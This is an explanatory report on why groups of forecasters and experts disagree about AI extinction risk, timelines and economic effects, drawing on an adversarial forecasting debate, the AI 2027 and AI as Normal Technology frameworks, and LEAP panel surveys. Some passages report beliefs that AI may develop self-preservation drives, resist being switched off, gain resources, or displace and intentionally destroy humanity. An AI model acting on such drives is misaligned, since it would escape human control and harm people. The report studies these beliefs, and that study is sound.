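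The suspicion is more plausible when applied to people who have argued for eight weeks. Once Alice and Bob noticed that everything depended on the boom, they would argue about that, and they could check those forecasts against data long before 2030. They would either converge or find out why their two numbers differed. Long debate tends to eliminate large, simple cruxes in this way, so the disputes that survive mostly lack one.

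If we keep each skeptic's reactions to the METR finding but weight them by the concerned group's probabilities for it, the median skeptic's value of information rises about 120-fold. In effect, the concerned group expects a result that would surprise the skeptics. Even that result would raise the median skeptic's estimate of extinction risk only to 1%.

### What happens after 2030

The third explanation, which has stronger evidence, is that the groups disagree about the more distant future. Both groups thought powerful AI was about 90% likely by 2100. But Rosenberg and colleagues also asked in what year AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future and have at least as large an advantage over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the skeptics, three of whom answered "never".

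In follow-up interviews and written comments, skeptics explained how AI could be better than people at nearly everything and still take centuries to replace them. The last few percent of tasks may matter most, as with self-driving cars. Machines may need far better bodies before they can control physical resources, and robotics usually lags behind software. Companies might run out of useful training data. The skeptics gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would be developed but not widely deployed by 2100, because of its cost or a collective decision, compared with 4% among the concerned.

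Much of the disagreement disappears when the forecasts cover a longer period and a wider range of harms. These included extinction caused by AI or by people using it, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in typical human well-being below 4 out of 10.

| Median probability of at least one of these harms | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
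| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The skeptics' column doesn't sum to the final row because that row is a separate median. Counting a wider range of harms, while keeping the date at 2100, reduces the ratio between the groups' forecasts from about 170 to less than 5. Then extending the period to a thousand years reduces it to 1.3. So the skeptics also expected trouble from AI, but they expected it to be slower and to leave survivors.

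This agreement is limited, because the groups had different harms in mind. The concerned group put a 12% chance on AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100, while the skeptics put it at about 0.02%. The skeptics gave a higher chance than the concerned group, 4% against 2%, to a collapse in well-being caused by people misusing AI, for example to run a surveillance state.

The concerned also thought a very good future more likely than the skeptics did. They gave a 38% chance to a future in which powerful AI is widely used, humanity survives in large numbers and typical well-being is above 8 out of 10. The skeptics gave it 13.5%, and thought a middling future, with well-being between 4 and 8, about twice as likely. The concerned expected AI to change life enormously, for better or worse, while the skeptics expected less change in either direction.

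Forecasts of economic growth fit the same pattern. The concerned put a 43% chance on the world economy growing by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, and the skeptics 2%. Every concerned forecast was higher than every skeptical one. Of the 22 participants, ten thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely and four thought it would make no difference. The other eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely, since an AI that produces so much wealth might be one that people have learned to control. Because of these mixed views and the very different probabilities, learning the answer to the growth question would be expected to widen the median pair's disagreement by about 5%.

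### A difference in worldview?

Differences in long-term expectations describe the disagreement more fully but don't explain its source. No participant had data on the year 2450, so Rosenberg and colleagues turn to a fourth explanation, that the groups had different worldviews. In this report's terms, a worldview combines background priors with opinions about what counts as good evidence.

The skeptics started from the prior that change is slow, and the concerned started from what has happened to less intelligent species. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Skeptics thought it was the claim that a species hundreds of thousands of years old would die out within a lifetime, whereas the concerned thought it was the claim that humans would go on living safely beside something much more intelligent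 than themselves.

The two groups also trusted different kinds of argument. The concerned were willing to rely on theoretical reasoning with several steps, such as the argument that gaining resources and avoiding being switched off would help an AI system achieve almost any goal. The skeptics accepted that AI systems could behave this way but wanted evidence that they do. One skeptic, Gus, had spent enough time on thought experiments at college to regard them with "a high degree of skepticism". An in-principle solution to the alignment problem, accepted by most people who had studied it carefully, would cut the median concerned forecast from 25% to 2% but leave the median skeptic's at 0.1%.

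If people differ in their priors and in the evidence they accept, they can understand each other perfectly and still argue for weeks without changing their views, because most of their arguments rely on evidence that one side discounts. These differences would also explain why skeptics said they would respond to demonstrations, while the concerned said they would respond to theory. But several other explanations fit the same observations.

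FRI's choice of participants could have produced much of the stalemate. The skeptics had already spent months in the XPT with experts and rewards for persuasion, and FRI picked people whose forecasts there were below 1%, which excluded any superforecaster the XPT had convinced. FRI recruited the concerned group largely through recommendations from a funder that had long treated AI as a serious risk, and through the wider effective altruism community, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. People in such a network have often read the same essays and tested their opinions on each other. Selecting the firmest members of two camps is a sensible way to study a disagreement, but the result is weak evidence of how easily ordinary experts or forecasters would change their minds.

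The selection of participants also makes it hard to isolate the effect of worldview. The groups differed in profession, social circle and forecasting experience as well as in their attitude to theory. They may also have differed in personality, since the skeptics worked longer, met more deadlines and answered more emails. Because all these differences separate the same two groups, the study can't show which of them matters.

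Each side also had only eleven people, so Rosenberg and colleagues tested how much the ranking of questions depended on chance. They drew many new groups of eleven at random from the original participants, allowing repeats, and ranked the questions again each time. A few results held up. In every redrawn group, economic growth by 2070 was more informative to the concerned than almost any other question. Much of the rest of the ranking was noise, especially among the skeptics, which is a good reason not to infer a worldview from the order of the cruxes. The main result depends less on chance. The highest skeptic and the lowest concerned participant ended at 2% and 2.4%, but they had started nearly as close, at 3% and 4%. The other ten skeptics all finished at 1.1% or below, and the other ten concerned participants at 9% or above.

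Group loyalty may also have kept views from moving. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. News that leading alignment researchers had halved their estimates had 2.43% of the maximum information value for the median concerned participant and none for the median skeptic. News that superforecasters had become worried had 1.15% for the median skeptic and 0.43% for the median concerned participant. This pattern could reflect conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants treated a change of mind by people they trust as a sign of strong new evidence.

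The second interpretation seems better supported, at least for the skeptics. Nine of the eleven were superforecasters, so asking them whether superforecasters will change their minds is partly asking whether they will change their own. They also didn't commit to adopting the group's view. If the median superforecaster reached 5% or more, the median skeptic would move only to 1%. Still, loyalty can affect whose reasoning people trust without their noticing. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that the pressure was greater on the concerned side, since people who believe they are helping to prevent the end of the world have more to lose by being wrong than superforecasters who move from 0.1% to 2%.

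Another reader questioned whether the concerned especially like long arguments. No one has ever built a superhuman AI or a technology that killed everybody. Someone who expects this to continue can just cite the record, while someone who expects a change has to explain what will be different and why, which takes several steps. On this view, the length of the argument depends on the position a person defends, and the skeptics would also need long arguments if they were predicting a change.

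The reader who had raised the problem of bias accepted this but thought it didn't help the concerned group much. The reader argued that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when people have no choice but to make them, and that this one had failed to persuade people selected for their forecasting records. That is a reasonable argument against great confidence in a high forecast, but it is weaker support for 0.12%. The superforecasters earned their records on short-term questions, where precedent is usually a good guide, and the skeptics also relied on a chain of steps when they multiplied the probabilities of everything that would have to go wrong.

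A third reader suggested distinguishing these explanations by having the same people debate subjects unrelated to AI, and Rosenberg and colleagues would like to try something similar. If the concerned participants also gave more weight to theoretical arguments on those subjects, the two groups would differ in how they weigh evidence in general. If they did so only for AI, attachment to a particular conclusion would become a more likely explanation.

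## What does a disagreement between whole frameworks look like?

Researchers had to infer the worldviews in the 2023 debate from interviews and from answers to other questions. Two rival accounts of AI's future, both published in April 2025, are easier to compare because each team states what it thinks causes what. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe a detailed scenario in which AI overtakes people during 2027. They considered that the single most likely year, though their median dates were later. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote the second account, *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet, and they object to treating AI as something like a separate species.

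### Two causal chains

In *AI 2027*, AI advances by automating the AI companies' own research. First comes an automated coder, AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Next comes a superhuman AI researcher, so capable that the company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without it. Each generation of AI then helps build a better one, so progress speeds up. In the scenario, getting from full automation of coding to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, takes about a year.

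Most of the steps in Narayanan and Kapoor's chain take place in the rest of society. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) divides the chain into four stages: researchers develop a capability, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws change to suit them. Each stage has its own speed limit. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the enormous cost of not modernising it is plain.

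Suppose, with invented numbers, that the four stages take 2, 2, 6 and 10 years, 20 in total. If AI makes the first stage ten times as fast, the total falls only to 18.2 years. In the *AI 2027* framework the total could fall much further, because faster research would soon produce AI that could speed up the later stages too. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replied to the essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputing the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict speed limits apply to its progress.

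### What the two teams agree on

In July 2025, members of both teams spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and found none. That November, Narayanan and Kapoor published a statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini. Much of it depends on the term "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence). They define this as AI that learns, adapts, works independently and coordinates at least as well as top humans, and does virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply.

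They agree on five forecasts:

- AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives.
- Strong AGI would not be normal if companies developed and deployed it in the near future.
- AI will probably match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks, or standard tests, within a few years.
- AI may still fail at errands such as booking a flight in 2029, and strong AGI probably won't arrive before then.
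- AI will be at least as important as the internet.

The other six points concern policy. Both teams think nobody has solved alignment and that current AI shouldn't control critical systems. They want developers to disclose their safety measures and accept independent audits, and they want governments to build technical expertise. Both teams generally welcome the spread of AI through the economy, but think a secret burst of rapid AI progress would be dangerous.

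Several disputes remain:

| Question | *AI 2027* team | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| What sets the pace? | AI research, which accelerates sharply once AI automates it | Feedback from real-world use, and the speed of adoption |
| What do high benchmark scores show? | Some are important evidence that automated research is close | Little about how easily AI could do the actual job |
| When will strong AGI arrive? | Medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035 | No date, but people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years |
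| How can people control AI? | Alignment is essential, because other controls will fail on superhuman AI | Alignment helps, but other controls will help manage the effects too |

### What remains after assuming strong AGI

The two teams' largest dispute seems to disappear if both assume strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if companies develop and deploy it within a decade, the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful. Someone who asked both teams how likely strong AGI is by 2035, and then what its effects would be, might conclude that they share a model and differ in one input.

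That conclusion would be wrong, because Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about the date come from their framework. They don't expect a laboratory to build strong AGI by making language models larger. In their view, such abilities are properties of a system and its surroundings together, and developing them requires feedback from the real world, which takes time. So they expect the slow process that delays AI's effects to delay strong AGI too. A variance decomposition would record this as disagreement about pace, even though it results from the two teams' disagreement about how the world works.

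The concession also applies only if companies deploy strong AGI as well as develop it. If a company built it but kept it in a laboratory, the teams could still disagree about how fast it would spread. The dispute over control isn't settled either. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that controlling AI without alignment doesn't seem particularly hard, but the joint statement doesn't include their answer for strong AGI. If strong AGI arrives gradually, they consider it too distant to foresee or plan for.

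### Both positions in November 2026

At first, AI progress was slower than the *AI 2027* scenario predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised the estimate to about 75%. The team's timelines nevertheless got shorter during 2026. Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported only slight further changes in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

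A much larger change came on 10 November. METR had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of the paper's model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

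All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is hard to reconcile with the prediction in the joint statement that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029.

Their results still vary with the method. Simple extrapolations put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model gives February 2027 when they keep only runs that match the 1.7 figure, and a later date when the runs must also match a slower speed-up in May. They published quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors. But someone could change any of these dates by correcting an input, without questioning whether automated research leads to superintelligence.

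On the same day, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They classify opinions by how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and the bottlenecks that slow its effects. By their account, many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics take only the first seriously, while people who want to protect existing institutions from AI take only the second seriously. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan want to take both seriously.

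Narayanan and Kapoor barely mentioned self-improving AI in their original essay, because they thought outside bottlenecks would prevent it from leading to superintelligence. Measuring progress towards self-improving AI is now the first item on the new organisation's research agenda. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think human and organisational change will set the pace.

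In the researchers' first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced. The researchers see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. METR instead measured the overall speed of a company where people and AI work together, so both findings could be right.

### Tools and agents

These two teams include only a handful of people. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) looked for similar differences among 111 AI experts, about 10% of those contacted. Two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated nine statements on a five-point scale, and Field drew a network of the beliefs that tended to go together.

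The network had two clusters. People who thought future AI systems would be tools without their own goals also tended to think catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off AI that behaves badly. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. People with the "uncontrollable agent" view expect advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

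But the network connects statements and doesn't sort people into camps, so it could look much the same if respondents ranged evenly from one view to the other. The average rating of the "tools" statement was 3.06, almost exactly the middle of the scale, which fits either pattern.

Field also asked how well respondents knew certain ideas, including instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals are. The abstract states that only 21% had heard of it, but the detailed results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Since 51% of respondents expected drives for self-preservation to emerge, some of them must have accepted much of the idea without knowing the term.

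Respondents familiar with instrumental convergence were somewhat less likely to believe that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The difference was clearer for scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Only 15% of those familiar with it thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

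Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. But scepticism could equally cause the unfamiliarity, because people who think the danger is imaginary have little reason to read about it. Or people may join the AI safety community for some other reason and pick up both its vocabulary and its worries. The sample included about ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme in which Field did the survey. They knew the safety terms better than other respondents and rated "overstated" 1.57 on average, against 3.27 among academics, so this small group may account for part of the correlation.

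An experiment within the survey gives little support to the idea that unfamiliarity causes skepticism. Each respondent read a short passage, chosen at random from three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article about AI. None of the passages changed their opinions much. Only 87 people got past this stage, and the reading took less than five minutes, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Still, the skeptics in the 2023 debate could list the other side's main arguments and weren't persuaded, so teaching people the vocabulary probably wouldn't change many minds.

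### Premises on a podcast

In their podcast study, Koçak and colleagues examine the reasoning behind such opinions, using interviews that usually last two to three hours. Two language models separately broke each guest's argument into a conclusion and its premises, including unstated ones, and a third model compared and merged the results. For each pair of an optimistic and a pessimistic conclusion on the same topic, the models then judged whether one person could hold both.

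On existential risk, the two conclusions were incompatible in 82% of 9,182 pairs. On employment, they were incompatible in only 37% of 2,358 pairs, so a guest who is optimistic about AI and jobs and one who is pessimistic are often making different points that could both be true.

Where two conclusions did clash, the models looked for the premises behind the dispute. On existential risk, the central question was whether engineers can design the behaviour they want into advanced AI or whether it will develop properties nobody anticipated. On employment, it was whether the history of technology still applies. Optimists expected AI to create jobs as earlier inventions had, while pessimists thought AI could do the new jobs too. Moral values played a small part here too. In both debates, the guests mostly disagreed about causes and which past cases are relevant, so their frameworks differed.

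Yann LeCun disagreed on seven points with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. The seven points stem from three underlying questions: whether AI will develop gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AI systems could defeat rogue ones, and whether past success with countermeasures matters when humanity may get no second chance.

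LeCun compared AI safety to the jet engine, which engineers made safer over decades. Yampolskiy compared it to a perpetual motion machine. In the models, this difference in analogies follows from the dispute about gradual progress, but it could be the other way round, since someone who has a jet engine in mind will naturally expect gradual improvement.

Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. They compared the arguments with summaries written by language models, so they could not catch anything the summaries had left out. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that the labels don't separate disputes about the world from disputes about what counts as good evidence.

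One podcast is a narrow sample. A single host questions every guest, and in an earlier version of the analysis about 88% of the speakers were men. Academics and technology executives made up more than 60% of those who discussed AI risk. A few talkative guests can also have a large effect on the results, because the same conclusion appears in many pairs. Koçak and colleagues allow for this overlap in their statistics, but the results still describe only the people who appeared on the show, many of whom have strong public positions on AI.

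### Telling frameworks from inputs

A practical test for a difference in frameworks is to ask whether the two sides would draw opposite lessons from the same observation. The usual rule for revising a probability shows why this works:

odds after = odds before × P(observation if the claim is true) / P(observation if the claim is false)

Suppose two people are judging the claim that AI will transform the economy by 2035, and they see AI pass every programming test while software companies keep hiring. If they agree that this observation is twice as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, both raise their probabilities, one from 10% to 18% and the other from 50% to 67%.

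Now suppose both start at 50%, but one of them thinks the observation is twice as likely when the claim is false, because they take it as a sign that passing tests doesn't replace workers. That person falls to 33% while the other rises to 67%. Since they started at the same probability, the split must come from their different models of what the observation means.

The two sides also interpret data on AI adoption differently. Those who think adoption is exceptionally fast often cite ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that trying a product is different from reorganising work around it. They point out that almost a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models were released, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. In their experience, each side becomes more certain of its interpretation as more evidence comes out.

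An observation can also matter a lot to one side and little to the other. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that neither the disappointing release of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 nor a breakthrough the next day should affect anyone's view of their thesis, because the thesis concerns what happens after a capability exists. The *AI 2027* team, by contrast, can move a forecast by more than a year in response to evidence of faster AI research. But Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement, so METR's estimate should probably matter somewhat to them too.

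The test works only if both sides accept the observation and understand it in the same way. Otherwise, one side may just distrust the measurement. People who draw opposite lessons from an observation also don't always fall into the expected camps. In the 2023 debate, for example, the METR question divided the concerned participants.

Another sign of different frameworks is that one side can't answer the other's conditional question. The *AI 2027* team pressed Narayanan and Kapoor to describe the world in 2035 or 2045, or whenever AI has transformed it. They declined, because they think such scenarios make sense only within the other worldview and that human choices could lead to radically different futures. By contrast, the economists who forecast growth under rapid AI progress accepted the scenario and gave a number, even though they disagreed with the optimists about the answer.

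Refusing to give a forecast is weaker evidence of a disagreement between frameworks than drawing opposite lessons, since the question may be badly specified or the person may just be cautious. Someone unsure about 2045 could still give a wide range. Narayanan and Kapoor also make predictions that others can check, such as that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections and other geopolitical events. But if a survey required them to enter a date for strong AGI, analysts would see another late forecast and could easily miss the reason for it.

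## Do profession and country predict the forecast?

Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy are both computer scientists, but they reason about AI in very different ways. Profession might still predict forecasts on average, and so might the country where someone studied or works. To find out how much, we have to compare the gap between two groups with the spread of opinion within each.

### Who answers LEAP's questions

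LEAP is a good source on profession because people in several professions answer the same questions at the same time. Murphy and colleagues wanted the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult, so they invited highly cited computer scientists, economists who study AI and technology, staff who had worked on leading models or at well-funded AI companies, and researchers at think tanks. In the first three waves, 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 industry employees and 68 economists completed at least one survey. The panel also included 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

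Most of the experts on the researchers' lists did not take part. Only 57 of 1,640 industry professionals completed a survey (3.5%), compared with 96 of 881 policy researchers (10.9%). People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of the invited experts but 28% of the respondents. Employees of top AI labs made up 18% of the invited experts but only 8% of the respondents.

To correct for this, Murphy and colleagues weight the answers to match the invited experts in age, experience, employer, ties to effective altruism and several other traits. The weights barely change the results, which is reassuring, but they can't correct for differences in opinion. If worried economists were more likely to join than relaxed ones of the same age and background, the weighted sample would still overstate economists' worry.

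### How much does a label tell you?

For many questions, LEAP asks each person for a low, a middle and a high forecast. Murphy and colleagues use these to estimate the full range of outcomes that the person considers possible, then pool everyone's ranges. The variance of the pooled forecasts splits exactly in two:

total variance = average variance within one person's range + variance between people's expected outcomes

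Among experts, uncertainty about their own answers and disagreement with each other each make up about half of the total. Among the public, uncertainty about their own answers makes up only 37%, so members of the public seem surer of their answers relative to how much they disagree with each other.

The variance between people itself has two parts, the variance within groups and the variance between group averages. Cliff's delta gives a rough idea of how large the second part is. It pairs each person in one group with each person in the other, then takes the share of pairs in which the first person's forecast is higher minus the share in which the second person's is. Over 68 forecasts about AI progress, the delta between experts and the public averages 0.16. Ignoring ties, this means that a randomly chosen expert expects faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public 58% of the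 time.

If the forecasts in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a delta of 0.16 puts the group averages *d* = 0.29 standard deviations apart. For two groups of equal size, the label then accounts for

*d*² / (*d*² + 4) = 2%

of the variance between people. Between experts and superforecasters the average delta is 0.098, which corresponds to less than 1%. These are rough figures, because real forecasts rarely follow bell curves and because opposite differences on different questions cancel in the average. A single question can show a much larger effect. For the share of American taxi-app trips that driverless cars will provide in 2030, the delta between experts and superforecasters is 0.37, which corresponds to about 10%.

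The four expert professions differ even less. Murphy and colleagues compared every pair of professions on all 68 forecasts, which gave 408 comparisons. Only 32 were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 20. The researchers conclude that computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers largely expect the same future, despite the popular idea that economists are sceptical and people at AI companies are enthusiastic.

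That conclusion is reasonable for large differences. But with about 70 people in each profession, by a rough calculation, such a test reliably detects a difference between two professions only if, in at least 63% of pairs with one person from each, the higher forecast comes from the same profession. Profession could therefore explain up to about 5% of the variance in forecasts on a question, and the test would often miss it.

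### Questions that divide the groups

The next table gives median forecasts from several waves of LEAP, including two that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in the spring of 2026.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US taxi-app trips in driverless cars, 2030 | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| Share of sales of recently approved US drugs that comes from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 25% | 45% | 15% |
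| Chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| Year when AI can do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest software task AI can do with 80% success at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |

Superforecasters expect less than half as many driverless trips as experts do, but nearly twice the share of drug sales, so they are not simply more cautious about technology. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of LEAP's fifth wave, they also expected AI to beat top human forecasters sooner than any other group did, with a median date of 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) disputes that summary, arguing that it differs greatly from the full report. Good Judgment employs the human forecasters, so it has an obvious interest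 in the question.

The public expects slower progress than experts in 71% of the 68 forecasts and faster progress in 21%. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the difference. Murphy and colleagues had earlier forecasting records for 832 members of the public, and the more accurate half didn't consistently expect faster or slower progress than the rest.

The groups largely agree on other questions, such as the one in the last row of the table. They also give similar forecasts for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). LEAP defined AGI as commercially available AI that outperforms a strong professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost. Experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the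 median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Both groups also told the Forecasting Research Institute there is a 50% chance that by 2030 the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds.

In a third example, all the groups gave similar forecasts of whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. The median expert put the chance at 10% by 2027 and 60% by 2040. But the middle half of experts ranged from 30% to 81% for 2040, a far wider spread than any gap between groups. Agreement between professions doesn't guarantee accuracy. AI seems to have solved one of the problems in September 2026, as Todd writes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), years earlier than most panelists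 expected.

### The same professions in two samples

If economists as a profession held a typical view, two separate samples of them should give similar answers. We can check this because LEAP's February 2026 wave repeated part of the economists' growth survey. For both surveys, "AI experts" here means industry staff and policy researchers.

| Median forecast | Economists, growth survey | Economists, LEAP | AI experts, growth survey | AI experts, LEAP |
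|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 | 10% | 20% | 15% | 23% |
| Annual US growth around 2050 if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| Middle half of those growth forecasts | 3.0% to 4.5% | 3.1% to 5.6% | 3.1% to 10.0% | 3.7% to 11.1% |

Forecasts of the chance of rapid progress vary more with the sample than with profession. LEAP's economists put the chance ten points higher than the other survey's economists, whereas economists and AI experts in the same survey differed by only three to five points. Profession matters more for growth forecasts. AI experts expected about two points more growth than economists in each survey, while each profession's median differed by at most 0.7 points between surveys.

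Differences in recruitment could explain the gap in the chance of rapid progress. The growth survey deliberately included famous economists who don't necessarily work on AI, along with specialists in AI, growth and technology. LEAP's economists had agreed to answer questions about AI every month, which someone who expects little from AI might not bother to do. Timing could also explain the gap, because LEAP asked everyone in February and early March, after some of the growth survey's respondents had answered.

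Both surveys recruited members of the public through the same online platform, and the median chance they gave to rapid progress was 19% in one survey and 20% in the other. This is some evidence against timing as the explanation for the difference between the experts' forecasts, unless the winter's AI news reached experts but not the public.

Economists and AI experts also differ more in their high forecasts than in their low ones. In the growth survey, a quarter of economists expected growth of 3.0% or less under rapid progress, and a quarter of AI experts expected 3.1% or less. But the top quarter of economists expected at least 4.5%, while the top quarter of AI experts expected at least 10%. Someone who expects very high growth is therefore much more likely to be an AI expert, while a modest forecast could easily come from either profession.

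Profession explains little of the spread in unconditional forecasts. For growth around 2050, the variance of the pooled forecasts is 4.69 for economists, 5.23 for AI experts and 5.03 for both together. If the two professions had the same average forecast, the combined variance would be a weighted average of the other two, or about 4.92. The remaining 0.11, about 2% of the total, comes from the gap between the averages. For growth to 2030, that share is close to zero. The pooled forecasts cap growth at 10%, which shrinks the gap by trimming the AI experts' highest answers, but profession would be a major source of the spread only if those answers were treated very differently.

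These results are consistent with Murphy and colleagues' findings. Their 408 comparisons covered questions where it is clear whether a higher or lower answer means more AI progress, such as test scores and adoption. They left out employment by sector, where this is unclear. Economists seem to differ from other experts mainly on the subject they specialise in.

### Training, information or selection?

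Two professions' forecasts can differ because their members learned different things in training, because some of them have private information, or because people with different expectations chose different careers.

Training is a plausible reason for the economists' low growth forecasts. Economists study a long record of steady growth and many technologies that took decades to raise productivity, and they learn models in which the slowest part of a process limits the whole. We expect this training to affect growth forecasts much more than forecasts of mathematics scores, which roughly matches what the surveys found. A stronger test would be to ask doctoral students for forecasts at the start and end of their degrees. If future economists already expected less growth than future computer scientists in their first week, their doctoral courses couldn't have caused that difference.

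Private information should matter most inside AI companies, where staff use models months before anyone else. It should mainly help them forecast near-term AI capabilities, and the advantage should disappear once a model is public. LEAP's industry group didn't stand out, but only 20 of its 76 members worked for one of five leading companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia), so the panel provides little evidence about people with access to unreleased models.

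Company leaders do expect faster progress than other groups. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, far sooner than the median LEAP expert expected. Todd compared predictions with what happened over the following 18 months and found that company leaders had expected slightly too much progress, experts too little, and superforecasters and the public the least. Todd informally estimated that developments the leaders expected within six months took between six and eighteen.

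We'd expect this if the leaders knew something that others didn't, but also if they were simply optimists forecasting during a period of fast progress. To tell which, we'd need their forecasts on questions where progress turned out slow as well as questions where it turned out fast. Only informed forecasters would be right about both. Todd, a LEAP panelist, successfully distinguished areas of fast change from areas of slow change in one case. Although Todd underestimated progress in mathematics and coding, he correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment so far.

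Subject knowledge alone doesn't seem to make forecasts much more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had answers by mid-2025, and found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall. But many of those experts worked on nuclear weapons, climate or pandemics, and few people in any field have the access that employees of leading AI labs have.

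Selection can occur when people choose a field and again when they decide whether to answer a survey. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone has a strong reason to become a safety researcher, while people who think the danger is imaginary have a reason to work on something else. Researchers with strong opinions may then be more willing to answer a survey. LEAP's excess of respondents with ties to effective altruism shows this second kind of selection, though the small effect of the weights suggests that it changed the overall medians little. But the weights only make respondents resemble the people Murphy and colleagues invited, so they can't correct for selection into the field.

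People who change jobs could help separate all three explanations. LEAP classifies panelists by their current employer, even if the researchers found them through academic papers, and plans to follow them for at least three years. Suppose academics who join an AI company shorten their timelines. If the change comes before the move, it looks like selection. If it comes afterwards and their former colleagues shorten theirs too when the company releases its next model, it looks like private information. If it comes afterwards and the difference lasts, they have probably learned a different way of thinking at the new job or been influenced by colleagues who share one.

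### Researchers from Asia and North America

AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, found a far larger gap between groups among researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Those who had been undergraduates in Asia gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task within about 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had been undergraduates in North America. The 44-year difference is more than twice the effect of answer format in the 2023 survey.

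Some of the regional gap may reflect who responded. Murphy and colleagues note that people who answered the 2016 survey had spent less time in the field and had fewer citations than those who didn't, and that these traits went with more optimistic dates. If the researchers from Asia were younger on average, part of the gap would be generational. "Asia" also combines countries as different as China, India and Japan. And because the survey sorted people by where they had studied, a researcher who left Beijing after a first degree and spent ten years in California would count as Asian.

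AI Impacts' later surveys combine all regions in their headline forecast dates, so those dates can't show whether the regional gap from 2016 has lasted. That gap is also a poor guide to opinion in 2026, because China has since built leading AI companies and researchers everywhere have seen what language models can do.

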